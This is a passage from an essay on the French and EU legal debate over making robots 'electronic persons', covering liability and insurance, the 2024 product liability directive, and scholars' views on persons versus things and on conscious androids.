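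Insurance solves the visitor's problem, but someone has to pay the premiums. If the money comes out of the robot's estate, the estate shrinks and the cover may eventually lapse. If the owner pays, Audit asks why she shouldn't insure her own liability instead. When the damage is 200,000 euros and the policy covers only 100,000, an owner who is liable herself must pay the other 100,000, whereas an electronic person with the same policy can add only the 50,000 in its estate.

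Some supporters of robot status wanted a limit of this kind. In *Le moment est venu de reconnaître un statut juridique aux robots*, the Swiss lawyers Métille and Guyot (2015) proposed that owners register and insure robots before letting them into open spaces. The robot would then be liable itself, up to an insured amount set according to the risks it posed. They left open whether a private home with visitors would count as an open space. If it did, our visitor's compensation would depend entirely on whether someone had estimated the risk correctly.

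The electronic person does better than existing law in one situation, when the owner has no money or insurance and the visitor can't prove a defect. In that case, 50,000 euros set aside in advance is better than nothing. But compulsory insurance for owners would also provide ready money, and could cover the whole loss.

The Parliament's text did not require victims to bear such losses. As Audit points out, paragraph 52 of the 2017 resolution called for a future law not to limit the extent of the damages victims could recover. A capped estate would contradict that if victims had no one else to claim from.

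Audit cites Loiseau only for the general link between making robots liable and relieving others of liability. The detailed argument about the robot's estate, its funding and its insurance is Audit's own.

### The new product liability directive

Audit finished his article in December 2020, and EU law has since changed on several of the points that troubled him. *Directive (UE) 2024/2853 du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive for products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Responsabilité du fait des produits défectueux* (2024). Robots already in people's homes on that date will remain under the old rules.

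Software, including AI systems, now counts as a product. When judges decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after the sale. Pulby (2025), in *La nouvelle directive sur les produits défectueux*, describes this as a move towards a "dynamic" assessment of defects. Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes, which contradicts Audit's view of learned behaviour.

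A manufacturer can also no longer use the defence that a defect appeared only after the sale if the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates within its control. Kowalski (2026), in *Rapport sur le projet de transposition en droit français de la directive*, a report for the Paris Bar, explains that a manufacturer may keep control simply by being able to supply updates, and gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that causes an accident after a faulty remote update.

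Victims will still have to establish a defect, but the directive makes this easier. A judge can order a company to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible, and must presume a defect if the company does not comply. The judge must also presume a defect if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the judge may presume the defect, the causal link or both once the victim shows they are likely. The company can contest these presumptions. The directive also abolishes the 500-euro threshold below which French victims could not claim for damaged property.

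If the care robot in the example had been sold in 2027, the visitor would have a much better chance of winning a claim against its producer, even if the robot had learned the dangerous route in the woman's home. That supports Loiseau's preference for adapting liability rules over creating a new legal person, but it also suggests that the rules in force in 2018 needed some adapting, at least for claims against producers.

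France has been slow to transpose the directive. In December 2025 the member of parliament Sacha Houlié asked the justice minister, in *Délais de transposition de la directive européenne 2024/2853*, when the government would present a bill and whether it would be part of the long-delayed reform of civil liability. The ministry sent out a draft for consultation on 27 January 2026. Kowalski found that the draft adopted most of the new rules but did not expressly cover the destruction of private data, medically recognised psychological harm or the liability of software component makers.

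According to actuEL DJ's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l'avenir incertain*, in early December the government had just introduced a 52-article bill to adapt French law to EU law, although its previous such bill had not yet passed. France will therefore probably miss the deadline. If it does, victims could not rely on the directive directly against a private manufacturer, but French courts would have to interpret the existing articles in line with it as far as possible.

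A second European proposal, on liability for artificial intelligence, would have made it easier for victims to prove fault and its causal link to what an AI system did. Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues (2026) report in *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* that the Commission announced in February 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposal and formally did so on 6 October 2025. EU law therefore has no general liability regime specific to AI. French victims of robots lose less from this than victims in countries that rely more on fault, because French law holds a custodian liable even without fault.

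### AI agents and the ability to stop them

Loiseau's test for robots is harder to apply to the AI agents of 2026, programs that carry out tasks such as purchases or payments on a user's behalf. The user and the company that runs the service can usually both stop an agent, so the ability to stop it doesn't show which of them should pay. An agent may also complete a transaction before anyone has looked at it. The test may not apply at all, because French courts may refuse to treat a program without a body as a thing in anyone's custody.

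The new directive fills only part of this gap. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault, but not for money the agent loses. The article reports that JPMorgan makes the client bear its own agent's losses. To recover them, a client would have to rely on the contract or prove that someone was at fault.

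## How did French scholars and European lawmakers respond?

The French scholars who discussed Loiseau's article mostly agreed that the robots of the time should not become legal persons. They disagreed about why, and about whether the same would be true of future machines. The European institutions dropped the idea of legal personality for robots within a few years.

### Rouvière on what a legal category does

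Rouvière praised Loiseau's article as very perceptive. He added that he doubted the electronic person could remain a purely technical device, because legal categories have "ontological effects," meaning they change what people take things to be.

In his account, a legislature first gives robots legal personality for a limited purpose. Lawyers then tend to treat this legal construction as a description of something real. They can use it to make new arguments and analogies, since robots might now claim whatever the law grants to other persons. Eventually, robots count as persons because the law gave them legal personality, even though it seemed only to recognize a status they already had.

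As an example, Rouvière compared robots to slaves. Robots bear numbers and work without rest, so they might demand moderate wear, careful upkeep and a reasonable lifespan. Today a hotel that runs its cleaning robot until it breaks harms only its own property. If the robot were a legal person, someone could argue on its behalf that the hotel owed it maintenance. Rouvière granted that this sounds like legal science fiction as long as a robot cannot draft a claim and summon its owner to court. Language models now write legal documents, so drafting is no longer much of an obstacle. But a robot still has no standing to sue, which legal personality would give it.

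Rouvière thought the risk was greater with robots than with idols or rivers. Idols and rivers have no will, so their personality is plainly a fiction, but a robot imitates human actions, and people may take its legal personality as recognition of a fact. He recalled that medieval jurists restricted legal fictions by requiring them to imitate nature. An adoptive parent, for example, had to be older than the child by a natural margin. This restriction offers little protection when a machine is designed to imitate humans.

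The history of company law gives this thesis some support. In 1951 the jurist Georges Ripert, whom Slama quotes, called companies "robots" and warned readers not to be fooled by their human form, as they had neither a soul nor a body that could suffer. He evidently thought that lawyers needed the warning. But French judges have refused companies the Civil Code's right to privacy, so they can treat something as a legal person without giving it every right a human has. Rouvière explains how claims for robots would arise, but doesn't show that courts would accept them.

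### Robots and surrogate mothers

Marie-Anne Frison-Roche defended the division between persons and things in *La disparition de la distinction de jure* (2017), before Loiseau's article appeared. She began with a newspaper report about Sophia, a talking humanoid robot that Saudi Arabia had made a citizen, and compared it with the contracts under which surrogate mothers agree to bear children for others. She argued that people present the robot as a person and the surrogate mother as a thing, sometimes openly calling the mother an "oven".

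Frison-Roche explained both by money. She argued that companies were creating markets for services without limits, and that the law's division between persons and things stood in their way. In her view, the division protects weak human beings because nobody can own another person or validly consent to being owned. Without it, she argued, the weak would become the property of the strong.

This explains why a lawyer might worry about robot personality without caring about robots. Audit's commercial argument is less convincing. Her most vivid example is a market in sex robots that customers may humiliate, torture and break. That market needs robots that look like people but are legally things, since a robot with rights could object. Audit also doubts that legal personality would help sales, as she thinks no child would beg for a robot because it was a legal person. Manufacturers might gain from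 a limit on their liability, but that is a different argument.

Frison-Roche insisted that the division between persons and things is legal, not natural, and that politicians must therefore choose to uphold it. Rouvière (2018) reviewed her article in *Robots et mères-porteuses*, sharing her alarm but rejecting this premise. If only the law separates persons from things, he asked, how could anyone object when the law stops separating them? He thought the division was legal because it was natural. In his view, a legislature is free to call a robot a person, but people can still judge that decision against what robots and humans are.

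Frison-Roche would consider an electronic person a dangerous political choice, and Rouvière would add that it misdescribes the world. Loiseau's wording seems closer to Frison-Roche's view. In a passage from the 2018 article that Slama quotes, he wrote that personified robots would upset the "construit juridique" (legal construct) and pervert the division between persons and things along with its "ordre de valeur" (order of values). Someone can defend a legal construct as worth keeping for its values without claiming that nature imposed it.

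Slama also groups Loiseau with Frison-Roche because both feared that personality for machines would accompany the artificial enhancement of some humans, chiefly those who could pay. Another civil lawyer, Jean-René Binet, raised a related worry in June 2017. He asked what would happen to people with less intelligence and autonomy if those qualities became the main grounds for personality.

### Slama's android of the future

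In 2019, Slama described many civil lawyers as strongly opposed to robot personality, including Loiseau, whom he quoted. Loiseau found the Parliament's requirement of a physical body, however small, too approximate to be a sensible criterion. He called a robot that was a person but still had an owner a "chimère, mi-personne mi-chose" (a chimera, half person and half thing). He also expected that once robots had a social role, people would draw on the "stock" of human rights for the robots' benefit.

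Slama starts by assuming that androids will one day be "sovereign", able to govern themselves because they have acquired reason and perhaps consciousness, though he acknowledges that this may prove false. He makes this assumption in response to Xavier Bioy, a legal scholar who had argued in 2013 that artificial intelligence would never have a will of its own, and that an android could therefore never have a legal status for its own sake. Bioy also predicted a war of sovereignty if androids were allowed to determine their own status, because he thought two legal orders could not coexist.

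Slama replies that beings with reason could recognise the same quality in humans and live with them on reciprocal terms. He points out that those who held political power eventually shared it with Protestants, Jews, former slaves and women, after long excluding them as different or less capable. The comparison holds only if androids really have the capacities he assumes, as the members of those groups always did.

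Against Loiseau, Slama argues that a conscious android would no longer be property. It would move from the category of things to that of persons, and the division between the two would survive, though he wonders whether the world really has to be divided this way. His argument answers the charge of contradiction for an android that nobody owns, but not for the electronic person proposed in 2017, which its owner could still have bought and sold. Slama says he is writing about the future.

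He also says little about the transition. An android would presumably become conscious before any court or legislature freed it, and in the meantime it would be both a thinking being and someone's property. Slama's model is Andrew, the robot in Isaac Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man", who asks his owner for his freedom and then wins his rights one at a time. Loiseau's description would fit an android during that period, but the obvious remedy would be to end the ownership.

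Slama disagrees with Nevejans, the organiser of the 2018 open letter, about the rights an android with legal personality should have. She opposed personality for existing robots, but she had written that such an android should have all the fundamental rights of human beings. Slama thinks the rights could be adapted, as they already are for companies. He works through the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and suggests that an android would need protection for its memory more than for its replaceable body. He also suggests that it should have a supply of electricity and not be put out of service prematurely, and that it could earn wages and pay for the damage it caused out of its own money.

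The wages would give the android the money that the Parliament's electronic person lacked, but they would also remove much of the reason for buying a robot. Slama seriously proposes rights concerning upkeep and lifespan much like those Rouvière had imagined as a warning. As Loiseau predicted, Slama borrows from human rights, but he sees nothing wrong with that if the android is conscious.

### Audit's condition

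Audit concludes that legal personality for robots is unjustified today and will remain so in the near future. He disagrees with Loiseau about control but largely shares his view of why people propose personality. Audit finds the same unstated reason behind all the arguments for it: people have built something that looks like them and want the law to treat it accordingly. He compares this with Loiseau's remark that personality is only an "alibi" for an ideological proposal, made for the symbolic value of being a person. Audit more mildly attributes the proposal to a fascination fed by science fiction.

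Audit gives most attention to Bensoussan's claim that a robot's freedom to decide justifies a new status. In a July 2018 column for Lexing, Bensoussan was still calling the robot a social actor in the making. Audit answers that a robot has some latitude in how it performs a task, but humans set the task. Human freedom, he argues, includes forming one's own intentions and projects. He adds that a machine does not suffer when someone thwarts it.

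Audit shows how easily imitation deceives by describing a BBC documentary in which filmmakers placed a robotic monkey among real ones. The group adopted it, and when it fell and stopped moving, they gathered round as if a young monkey had died. He thinks lawyers who infer rights from a robot's apparent freedom make the same mistake. He also notes that Bensoussan's charter of robot rights has ten articles but gives robots only one right, a right to dignity limited to the personal data they store, and that nothing in the charter follows from robots' freedom.

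Other supporters wanted rights for robots to discourage cruelty, especially towards machines that resemble children or animals. Audit takes the concern seriously but would address it with criminal prohibitions, since the law can forbid an act without making its target a person.

Audit proposes a public register of robots, modelled on the one for ships, in addition to automatic liability and compulsory insurance for owners. It would record each robot's owner and any transfer of ownership. Victims could use it to find a person to sue, whereas the Parliament's register was meant to identify the fund behind a robot.

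In the second half of his article, Audit considers what might change the answer, surveying three lines of research. Artificial neural networks borrow from the way neurons work, but he describes them as tools for recognising patterns. Whole brain emulation, which Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out in a 2008 roadmap, would mean scanning a human brain in fine detail and reproducing its activity in software. The computer scientist Alain Cardon proposed in 2004 to build a thinking machine with a body, emotions and the ability to observe its own states. Audit thinks that only a machine as complex as Cardon's would seriously raise the question of legal personality, and that the answer should depend on whether the machine was conscious.

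He then imagines two futures. In one, biologists explain the brain entirely through the kinds of process they already know, and engineers reproduce those processes in a machine that behaves like a human being. It would then be hard to deny that the machine was conscious, and owning it would amount to slavery. In the other, scientists discover that consciousness depends on something outside the brain's machinery, which engineers cannot copy. Even the most convincing machine would then lack consciousness and have no claim to legal personality.

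The case between these two is harder. Scientists may still disagree about consciousness when a machine first claims to be conscious, or the machine may behave like a person but work quite unlike a brain. Audit's first future includes both similar behaviour and similar inner processes, so it does not settle what to do when only the behaviour is similar.

That case is closer now than when he finished writing in December 2020. He thought then that it would be a very long time before a robot could discuss a settlement with a victim's lawyer, but language models can now hold such a conversation. This weakens his practical objection that victims would always have to deal with a human representative. It doesn't affect his main condition, because he never accepted imitation as proof of consciousness.

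Loiseau's position on a conscious machine is harder to establish, since the passages that Slama and Audit quote concern robots that people own. He continued to work on AI law after 2018, editing the treatise *Droit de l'intelligence artificielle* with Alexandra Bensamoun, which was first published in 2019 and had a second edition in 2022. He opposed creating a new kind of person but evidently still thought that AI raised new legal questions.

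### The electronic person in the EU institutions

The European Commission did not take up electronic personality in its April 2018 communication on AI. It had also asked a group of experts to examine whether liability law could cope with new technologies. In their November 2019 report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*, the experts concluded that autonomous systems did not need legal personality for liability purposes, because the harm they cause can generally be traced to risks for which existing natural or legal persons can answer. Where it cannot, the experts preferred new rules for those persons.

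The experts also objected, as Audit would a year later, that an electronic person's own funds would in effect cap compensation. They expected victims to try to get round the cap by suing the people behind the machine, as creditors sometimes do with companies. The machine would also have to be able to acquire assets for its liability to mean much, which would raise further questions about its capacity to make contracts.

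In October 2020 the Parliament changed its position. In a resolution on civil liability for AI, it said there was no need to give AI systems legal personality, because the harm they cause is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them. In a second resolution that day, on intellectual property, it said that seeking legal personality for AI was inappropriate and could discourage human creators.

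The Parliament dropped the idea of making robots themselves liable as electronic persons. It instead proposed making the operators of high-risk AI systems liable without fault and requiring them to carry insurance. It defined an operator as someone who had some control over the risk and benefited from the system. The proposal capped compensation at two million euros for death or injury and one million for damage to property. In 2017, the Parliament had opposed a cap on damages.

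The experts and the Parliament reached the same practical conclusion as Loiseau, that compensation did not require a new legal person. This is not evidence that he influenced them, since the signatories of the open letter and many others had argued the same. The institutions did not adopt his larger thesis. They reasoned about who creates a risk and who can pay, rather than about the division between persons and things. Loiseau called legal personality for robots "monstrous", while they called it "not necessary", which left them more room to change their minds later.

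The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in June 2024, does not create electronic persons. It places duties on the people, companies and public bodies that develop, import, distribute or use AI systems. It is mainly a law on safety and fundamental rights and does not determine who compensates a victim. The product liability directive of the same year does not make machines liable either.
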